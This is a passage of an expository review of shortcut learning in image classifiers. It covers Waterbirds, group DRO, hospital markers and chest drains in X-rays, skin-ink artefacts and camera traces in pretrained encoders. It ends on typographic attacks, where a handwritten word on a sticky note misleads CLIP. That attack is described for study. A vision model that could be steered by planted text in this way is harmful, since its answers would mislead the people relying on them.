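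Pezeshki and colleagues attribute a feature's advantage to its strength, which depends on how large and how common the signal is, while Shah and colleagues attribute it to the simplicity of the boundary, so a complex feature can lose even when it is the better predictor. Starvation reduces the response to the weaker feature, but the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments ignored the complex features completely. The starvation analysis also depends on cross-entropy, whereas Shah and colleagues prove their result for a small network with a different loss, so cross-entropy cannot be the only cause.

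Results on Waterbirds can't distinguish between these accounts, because the backgrounds are probably both stronger and simpler features than the birds. The evidence that networks neglect a feature completely comes from constructed data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on such datasets because it lacked a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

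### The bird is often still in the network

A classifier that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. Its last layer combines the features that earlier layers calculate, but can give those that describe the bird too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this often happens. They kept the earlier layers of a trained network and retrained the last one on images in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. This recovered much of the lost accuracy.

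Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage from shortcut learning. They trained pairs of networks together on images of the same birds, one with backgrounds that almost always matched the bird and the other with random backgrounds. The two networks shared some layers, which learned from only one version of the images, and had separate copies of the rest. Comparing the networks' errors on test images with random backgrounds showed how much the shared layers contributed to the damage.

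ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, misclassified 2.1% of these test images after training on random backgrounds and 18.2% after training on matching ones. Training its earlier layers on matching backgrounds but its last layer on random ones removed 67% of that difference, leaving an error rate of about 7.4%. Across four architectures and three datasets, training the last layer on unbiased data removed between 67% and 88% of the increase in errors. This supports the finding of Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, although they trained the last layer after the other layers rather than alongside them.

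In the opposite combination, the earlier layers learned from random backgrounds and only the last layer learned from matching ones. This produced less than 1% of the damage on Waterbirds. The last layer can hardly adopt a shortcut if the earlier layers don't encode it clearly. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the earlier layers mainly encode the spurious feature and the later ones mainly stop using the core feature.

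The researchers found a similar division for an artefact. They blended a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using a different digit for each class. ResNet-18's error rate on photographs with random digits rose from 4.3% to 25.3%, and a last layer trained on such photographs removed 76% of the increase. The position of the encoding varied. In a small vision transformer with six blocks, about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit was in the second and third blocks, but 59% of the encoding of the link between gender and hair colour was in the fifth. Changing the learning rate of selected layers therefore works differently for each dataset and architecture.

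All these figures are for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Such a network can recognise many birds before it is trained on Waterbirds, which is probably one reason so much of the core feature survives. A network trained only on biased images may encode less of the core feature for a new last layer to use.

### Training for the worst group

A developer who knows about the backgrounds can change the goal of training. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

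min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ)],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, g for a group and E_g[ℓ] for the average loss in that group. In practice the training program keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weight of a group with a high loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and multiplies each training step by the weight of the image's group. The network can then no longer neglect 56 waterbirds on land because there are so few of them.

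This goal has no effect once a network has memorised the training images, because the loss is then near zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited training, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test set.

| Training | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Until every training image is fitted | 60.0% | 76.9% |
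| With a strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty helped group DRO considerably but made ordinary training worse, because a network that cannot fit every image lowers its average loss most by fitting the large groups. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, gives small groups further priority. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

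Group DRO needs the group of every training image, so someone has to know the spurious feature and record it. The labels can be imperfect, though. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the earlier layers on one part of the data and the last layer on another. The method also works when only the validation images have group labels. Using separate images makes sense because a network that has fitted its training set no longer makes mistakes on it that a new last layer could learn from.

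*Just Train Twice* (Liu et al., 2021) proposes a method that needs no group labels for the training images. It first trains a network in the ordinary way, but limits the training so that the network can't fit every image, and lists the images the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the same data, giving those images more weight. In the example of the 100 images, a classifier that has learned only the background gets exactly the five exceptions wrong. After one pass through Waterbirds, the network was right on only 7.1% of the training images in its worst group, which suggests that real errors can also be a good guide to the exceptions.

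The method still requires choosing settings, such as how long to train the first network and how much weight to add, and Liu and colleagues allow group labels on a small validation set for this purpose. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes an intermediate approach called Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses a small set of group labels to train a network that predicts the groups of the other images, then applies group DRO using those predictions.

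### Generative classifiers

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, removed the last source of group information by choosing all settings according to ordinary accuracy on data like the training set. They trained every network from scratch and also tested generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like, p(x | y), instead of directly learning the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). These classifiers obtain the label from Bayes' rule, by which p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) p(y).

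Their classifier was a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To classify a photograph, the program adds random noise to it and has the network predict that noise once for each possible class. It repeats this with several noise patterns and chooses the class with the smallest prediction error.

When an ordinary classifier uses the background to give a confident, correct answer, its loss is already almost zero, so learning the bird can barely reduce it further. A generative classifier's loss also depends on how well it models the bird's own pixels, so learning the bird still reduces the loss even after the network has learned the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Learning from Failure is another method that uses one network's errors to guide a second, and class balancing samples equally from each class.

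| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9% | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% |
| Class balancing | 31.6% | 68.9% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% |

When settings were chosen without group labels, Just Train Twice was hardly better than ordinary training on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA. Class balancing helped on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. The generative classifier had the best worst-group accuracy on both, though its lead on CelebA was only half a percentage point. It also raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.8% to 96.8%.

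These figures are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, whose networks were pretrained. On a dataset of online comments, the generative classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 61.4% but lowered average accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%. It also has to process each image several times for every class, which would take a lot of computation with ImageNet's thousand classes.

### Hard images and wrong labels

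Using a network's mistakes to find a neglected group assumes that the misclassified images are correctly labelled. Suppose a classifier that relies on the background assigns a probability of 0.95 to "landbird" for any forest scene. A correctly labelled waterbird in a forest has a loss of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A landbird in a forest mislabelled "waterbird" has the same loss, and the gradient with respect to each logit has magnitude 0.95 for both images. Training harder on high-loss images can therefore teach the network about birds, but it also teaches the network the wrong labels.

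This confusion can be common. Suppose 5% of the images have the unusual background and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The classifier's apparent mistakes are then the correctly labelled images with unusual backgrounds and the wrongly labelled images with typical ones. Each kind makes up 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of the training set, so half of these images have wrong labels. At a noise rate of 8%, the lowest estimate for real datasets in the survey by Song and colleagues, about 62% do.

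In the case with 5% noise, the background contradicts the label in every image on the list, while the bird agrees with the label in half of them and contradicts it in the other half. Extra weight on these images therefore pushes the network to reverse the background rule, but their effects on what it learns about the bird largely cancel. A small validation set with reliable labels would help the developer notice the damage and reduce the weight, but it would not show which training images were mislabelled.

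In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied methods for choosing a coreset, a small part of a training set that should train a network almost as well as the whole. Many of these methods score each image by difficulty and keep the hardest, which amounts to giving some images full weight and the others none. The researchers compared five scores and several selection rules on ten datasets with known spurious features.

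Some of the scores found images that contradicted the spurious feature. One counts how often a network learns an image and then forgets it during training. Its average precision for finding these images was 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random order. The gain was smaller on another dataset, MetaShift, where the score reached 35.9% and a random order 30.4%. Scores based on how far an image lies from similar images in a pretrained network's feature space were close to random on the more realistic datasets.

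Choosing difficult images sometimes produced a coreset with a weaker link between class and spurious feature, but this did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy in the networks trained on it. Dharmasiri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that images can be hard for many reasons, and that not all hard images help a network to generalise. Some are hard because their labels are wrong. Another of their scores, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, would be about 1.34 for both the waterbird in the forest and the mislabelled landbird.

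The smudged photographs with random labels are an extreme case of this problem. In that dataset, only smudged photographs have wrong labels. If a network had learned the objects from the clean photographs, its predictions would differ from nearly all the wrong labels, and Just Train Twice would give those photographs extra weight. Almost every image the method emphasises would then have a smudge, which a network could have used to identify unreliable labels.

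Treating the smudged photographs as a separate group in group DRO would not solve this. No rule that carries over to new images can reduce that group's average loss below ln 10, or 2.30. A network that assigned a probability of 0.1 to every class, whatever the picture, would have a loss of 2.30 in every group. A network that did this only for smudged pictures and classified clean ones perfectly would have the same worst-group loss, so the group DRO objective would not favour the better network.

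## Hospital stamps, chest drains and skin markings in medical images

A medical image often shows how a hospital handled a patient as well as what was wrong with them. A chest X-ray may include a metal letter a technician placed in the corner, or a tube a surgeon inserted. A photograph of a mole may include ink from a surgical pen. Hospitals treat people differently when they suspect a disease, so these artefacts tend to accompany the diagnosis. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups found classifiers that relied on such artefacts.

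### Pneumonia and the metal marker

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on X-rays of other patients from those two hospitals and on the Indiana X-rays.

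They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that an X-ray with pneumonia receives a higher score than one without. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined test set from its two training hospitals but only 0.815 on Indiana's X-rays. Tested on each training hospital separately, it reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the combined AUC therefore came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's, which the network could do without detecting pneumonia.

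A short calculation shows how far the hospital alone can go. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of all the X-rays with pneumonia from the two hospitals, and the NIH supplied 79.9% of those without. Pick one X-ray of each kind at random. The chance that the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH is 0.915 × 0.799, or about 0.731. In another 25.2% of pairs both come from the same hospital, and a tie counts as half. The AUC of a rule that looks only at the hospital is then

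0.731 + 0.252/2 ≈ 0.857.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

A network trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH's test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal letters that mark the patient's left or right side differed between hospitals, and heat maps showed that the network responded strongly to them. Removing the letters would not have been enough to hide the hospital, however. The researchers divided 100 of the NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, and on average about 36 of those regions could each identify the hospital alone with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners or image compression may have left traces across the whole image.

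To check that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every dataset, and only the rates at the individual hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both hospitals | AUC on Indiana's X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
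| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the first comparison has other possible explanations. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia more liberally, and its patients were sicker. Indiana also had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around the score of 0.815 is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at one of the hospitals did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained.

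The test patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH were all new to the network, so this was not ordinary overfitting. As with the horse tag, the shortcut also worked on the test set, which had the same hospitals, markers and pneumonia rates as the training set. Held-out accuracy correctly estimates how the network will do on new patients whose images are collected in the same way, but it doesn't show how much of that accuracy comes from the lungs and how much from the marker. A larger test set from the same source would only estimate the same misleading accuracy more precisely.

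Restricting the data to one hospital does not solve the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error on 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

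### The drain that treats the disease

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the thin edge of the lung. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH's 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found that 80% had one.

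The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure mostly reflected patients with a drain, who had already received treatment. A detector is most useful for untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening.

Testing at another hospital would probably have missed this fault, because other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues had already warned that a network of this kind might generalise well and still fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains. Measuring accuracy by subgroup does reveal the fault, but someone has to think of the subgroup and label it first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the subgroup automatically, by clustering the network's internal features for the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images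 in the cluster with more errors and 84% of those in the cluster with fewer. The same method did not work on a set of bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters.

A gap between subgroups does not by itself prove that the network uses the drain, because collapsed lungs without drains may simply be harder to see. Changing the balance of the data gives better evidence. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known difference in how well networks detect collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in men and women. It reports that the difference was significant with the natural distribution of drains but not when drains were equally common in both sexes, so the drains largely explained the difference.

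### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Most had taken the images of infected patients from one collection and the other images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their Dataset I combined 408 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with the 112,120 from the NIH. They call this near worst-case confounding, because almost any systematic difference between the collections also separates infected patients from the others.

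The equivalents of the two exceptional groups in Waterbirds were practically empty. Group DRO can give more weight to 56 waterbirds on land, but it has no examples to reweight when no infected patient comes from the healthy collection. Janizek similarly said in a 2021 report by the University of Washington's Allen School that techniques for weaker associations fail when the association is perfect.

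DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on Dataset I and tested them on Dataset II, which combined two collections from the same region of Spain. The AUC fell from 0.992 on new images from Dataset I to 0.76 on Dataset II. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be cleaner, but networks trained on it generalised no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on Dataset II and 0.70 on Dataset I. The gap remained when they used simpler networks or counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

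Saliency maps pointed to the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. To test the effect of the markers, the researchers then swapped them between an X-ray from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. They recorded the change in the network's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19.

| X-ray | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
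|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected patient, given the other marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | 49.8% |
| Infected patient, given the other marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.7% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the uninfected patient's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the infected patient's score as much. The marker therefore had a large effect on these two X-rays, but it did not reverse the diagnosis of the infected patient. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the score, from −11.24 to −4.77. These tests on individual images do not measure the average effect of a marker.

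DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at other hospitals can miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both datasets. If either is related to the diagnosis in both places, a shortcut based on it will still work in the external test. Some of the remaining 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts.

Other studies support the view that the data were at fault. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) also found that networks were accurate on images from sources used in training and performed poorly on images from other sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four COVID-19 collections with networks designed to detect particular shortcuts. Sharpness and contrast distinguished infected from uninfected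 patients in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in the other three collections, which medical professionals curated. DeGrave thought that doctors rarely or never used the faulty detectors, partly because they normally diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Ink, rulers and coloured patches on skin

Dermatologists often draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how this ink affects a commercial melanoma classifier already approved for the European market. The study compared images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out. Specificity is the share of benign moles the classifier called benign, and sensitivity is the share of melanomas it caught.

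| Version of the picture | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 84.1% | 17 | 95.7% | 0.969 |
| Ink beside the mole | 45.8% | 58 | 100% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 97.2% | 3 | 100% | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Doctors mark moles that worry them, so the ink presumably accompanied melanomas in the training pictures. Cropped pictures gave better results than even the clean originals. Other features of the surrounding skin may also have misled the classifier, or the larger view of the mole may have helped.

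The AUC fell by less than 0.05, while specificity fell by 38 percentage points. If ink adds about the same amount to every score, the ranking of the images barely changes, and neither does AUC, which depends only on ranking. But the threshold stays the same, so many benign moles now score above it. A subgroup in which every image has the mark can therefore have a good AUC even though the mark causes many false alarms.

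Whether ink is a shortcut depends on the task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network for distinguishing two stages of melanoma. The researchers left pictures with ink in the data. All the moles had needed removal, so ink was less likely to indicate the stage, although doctors might still have outlined the more alarming ones.

Rulers cause a similar error. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, noticed that their classifier was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the picture included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure lesions that concern them, and in the training data, lesions photographed with rulers were more often malignant.

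Coloured patches have the opposite effect. In a widely used public collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, all the pictures that include round coloured stickers show benign lesions. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, trained a standard network on the collection, then pasted patches into pictures of cancers and painted patches out of pictures of benign lesions. Adding a patch made the network misdiagnose significantly more cancers as benign. This error is more dangerous than a false alarm, which leads to an unnecessary examination, because a missed melanoma can kill. Retraining the network on patch-free pictures eliminated the shortcut.

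### Current medical models

Many medical classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on hundreds of thousands or millions of images, often together with the doctors' reports. Pretraining could in principle protect against shortcuts, as pretraining on ImageNet may have done in the horse-tag study. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, six of them medical, on pneumothorax. They kept each model's features fixed and trained a new last layer on a balanced set of 4,758 X-rays.

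The models had high AUCs, from 0.870 to 0.964. However, 73.7% of the patients with pneumothorax had a chest tube, compared with 11.2% of the others. Diagnosing pneumothorax in every patient with a tube, and in no one else, would give an AUC of about 0.81 on this dataset. The researchers therefore compared cases with and without a tube among the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, and concluded that the models used the tubes as a shortcut.

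One objection to the 2019 result is that untreated cases may just be harder to see. Comparing pneumothoraces of similar size partly answers this objection, but it does not show that the features contain no information about small pneumothoraces. The new last layer was trained on data in which chest tubes and disease occurred together, whereas last-layer retraining for Waterbirds used images in which background did not predict bird type. The subgroup was also small, with only 138 of the X-rays in the whole dataset.

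*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. With a new last layer trained on the NIH's X-rays, its AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without. That gap of 0.028 compares with 0.17 on the same collection in 2019.

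The two gaps are hard to compare, however, because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. If a drain raises the score of everyone who has one, it does not help the model tell which patients in the drain group have pneumothorax, just as ink on every mole had little effect on AUC. A model could therefore rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap. The drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from another network, and they were wrong in three of the five images the researchers picked out for inspection. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that MedCLIP shows signs of shortcut learning, and cite earlier work in which six models of this type all did better on X-rays with drains.

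General-purpose models that accept both pictures and text have the same weakness. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method for finding the visual concepts behind a model's answers. When the researchers asked a model to distinguish normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the most important concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These are signs that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

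Such cues can also give away the answers to test questions. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which describes a benchmark of medical questions with images, lists arrows pointing to the abnormality, catheters, manufacturers' names and portable-scanner labels as examples. For arrows and outlines, it advises removing the mark and testing the question again. A new model's high benchmark score is therefore not evidence that the problem has gone.

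On this evidence, newer designs still learn these shortcuts, and no sound measurement shows that the problem has shrunk. Developers do test for it more deliberately. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for example, trains on data in which 75% of the patients with pneumothorax have drains, to measure whether a correction works. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about chest X-rays, and the figures for ink and coloured patches on skin still come from older classifiers.

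### Teaching a network to reject bad images

In all these cases the networks used the mark as evidence for a diagnosis. In eye screening, networks have long learned to treat a visible defect as a reason not to diagnose. Programs check photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Blur, poor lighting or a dirty lens can make such a photograph useless.

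The usual solution is to have people label the quality of each picture. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) had eye specialists judge whether photographs were gradable and whether they showed disease, then trained the network to predict both. In *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019) published 28,792 retinal photographs labelled "Good", "Usable" or "Reject".

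For the network, this is an ordinary classification task. If graders mark every badly smudged photograph as "ungradable", the smudge, like the one on the cat photographs, predicts one label almost perfectly, and the entropy of the label given the smudge is close to zero. In the task of judging quality, the smudge is a core feature. People have already labelled the pictures to reject, so the network does not have to learn from contradictory diagnoses that smudged pictures have unreliable labels.

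The method can only flag defects that the graders recognised. It also learns their opinion of whether a picture is readable, not whether its diagnosis is correct, and a sharp photograph can have a wrong diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a similar tool for chest X-rays, AutoQC, which was built with radiologists' annotations and suggests images for a person to review before developers train on a collection.

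A system that rejects poor images can leave many ungraded in the clinic. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied Google's screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand. During the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images and the system rejected 393 of them (21%), so its coverage was 79%. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, so their photographs fell below the system's quality standard.

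The study's rules required patients with ungradable photographs to see an eye specialist, even if they had no sign of disease. For some, this meant another journey and time away from work. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when the system rejected one they thought was readable. Accuracy calculated on the accepted images does not measure any of these effects. The researchers later changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed the rejected photographs and the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel.

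## Camera traces and written words in large pretrained models

Chest X-rays revealed which hospital they came from even without the metal marker, and everyday photographs likewise contain faint traces of the camera that took them and the software that saved them. A person would not notice these traces, but networks pretrained on millions or billions of photographs can use them. Unlike these traces, a word on a slip of paper is easy to see, and it can mislead the same networks.

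The evidence covers two kinds of model. An image encoder converts a photograph into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and needs an added component, such as a simple classifier, to produce an answer. Other models pass an encoder's output to a language model and answer questions in text. The results on camera traces come from encoders with a simple classifier or a similarity search on top, while the SpuriVerse benchmark tests models that answer in text. Researchers have tested both kinds of model with paper labels.

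### Traces that nobody sees

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines why encoders respond to camera traces. It uses measurements from the same group's earlier study, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), which compared 47 encoders. Some learned from ImageNet's labels. Vision-language encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learned to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2, learned without labels or captions, by matching altered versions of the same picture.

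Some of the traces come from processing: JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and the resizing formula. Others come from taking the photograph, and depend on the camera's make and model, exposure time, aperture, light sensitivity and focal length. Cameras record these details in the photograph's file, but the encoders received only the pixels. The differences could be slight. For JPEG compression, Ramos and colleagues used quality settings of 75, 85 and 95, each with two ways of storing colour.

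To test whether an embedding contained a trace, the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding. For the six JPEG settings, accuracy exceeded 80% with the best vision-language encoders, compared with 17% for guessing. For the camera's manufacturer, the researchers masked the central 95% of each photograph so that its subject would reveal little about the camera. Accuracy still exceeded 20% with every vision-language encoder and 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers.

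An embedding can contain a trace that does not affect what the encoder is used for. The researchers therefore also classified photographs by the labels of the most similar training photographs, varying only the JPEG compression. In one arrangement, the test photograph had the same settings as the training photographs of its own class, and all other classes had different settings. In the other, it had the same settings as the other classes but not its own. Only the compression changed, so it caused any difference in accuracy, which Stojnić and colleagues call distraction.

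To test for camera traces, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph of a scene, an encoder had to find the other. This was harder when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, and encoders that were otherwise almost perfect could fall below 85% accuracy.

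Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive to camera traces, and self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive. However, when all the training photographs shared one setting and the test photograph had a different one, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when the settings matched. The traces do most harm when they correlate with the classes, as when a copyright tag tends to appear on photographs of horses.

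### How the link gets into the training data

Stojnić and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the same kind of coincidence in the pretraining data. People photograph different subjects in different ways. In Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web pictures, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

The researchers measured such links with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when the link is as strong as possible. The value between class and JPEG settings was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet and 0.067 in the version with about 21,000 classes. Networks of four designs were consistently more sensitive when pretrained on the larger version. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the two versions also differ in their images and number of classes.

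A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They gave each training photograph its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, which makes Cramér's V roughly equal to p. By that measure, ordinary ImageNet has a p of about 5%. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at each of several values of p.

At p = 0, the JPEG setting was almost impossible to predict from the embeddings. It became easier to predict as p rose, and the distraction grew. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell noticeably only when the link was strong, while accuracy rose on test photographs compressed by the same rule as the training set. Zech and colleagues had found the same pattern when they varied the pneumonia rates at two hospitals. Resizing and the camera's manufacturer also became easier to predict, although the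 experiment had linked only JPEG settings to the classes. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

The researchers repeated the test with captions and camera settings, using three sets of 6.4 million pictures from Re-LAION-2B. Encoders trained on the set with the strongest link between topic and camera settings showed the most distraction. The results for predicting the settings from the embeddings were less clear.

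The effect on a network trained on ordinary ImageNet is small. The table gives results for ResNet-50 with and without two remedies. One randomly changes the colour and sharpness of images during training. The other adds a linear layer after training, adjusted so that a second classifier can no longer recover the JPEG setting.

| Remedy | Accuracy in predicting the JPEG setting | ImageNet accuracy | Distraction by JPEG, in points | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera type |
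|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Random changes in training | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The traces changed the results by less than five points, even in arrangements designed to do the most damage. The added layer used only JPEG settings as its target, but it also reduced distraction by resizing and camera type. By contrast, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the study of carton watermarks, found that correcting one shortcut made others worse. Sensitivity to the traces can also be useful, as networks trained with a strong JPEG link were better at distinguishing computer-generated images from real photographs.

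Inspection by eye exposed the horse tag, but it would not expose these traces. Compression affects the whole picture, so a saliency map has no particular area to highlight, and a person looking at a group of similar maps has no mark to recognise. A developer who suspects compression can counter it simply by recompressing every training picture at random, as in the p = 0 condition.

Such traces could also accompany wrong labels. If heavily compressed pictures have less reliable labels, an encoder that preserves traces of compression could help a classifier identify those pictures. Neither study of camera traces tested this, since both examined only links between the traces and the subject of the picture.

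### Words on paper labels

CLIP can classify a photograph without a trained classifier by computing an embedding for each class name and choosing the name whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. In 2021 Goh and colleagues discovered that CLIP could classify a labelled object as whatever was handwritten on the label, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots. Researchers have since traced the effect to particular components in the image encoder's later layers, which pass information about written words into the final embedding. Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, so sensitivity to writing was probably useful in training.

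*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a larger scale. The researchers took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". The model had to choose between the object and the word. In a control version, the researchers painted over the writing but left the note in place, so that it hid as much of the scene as before.

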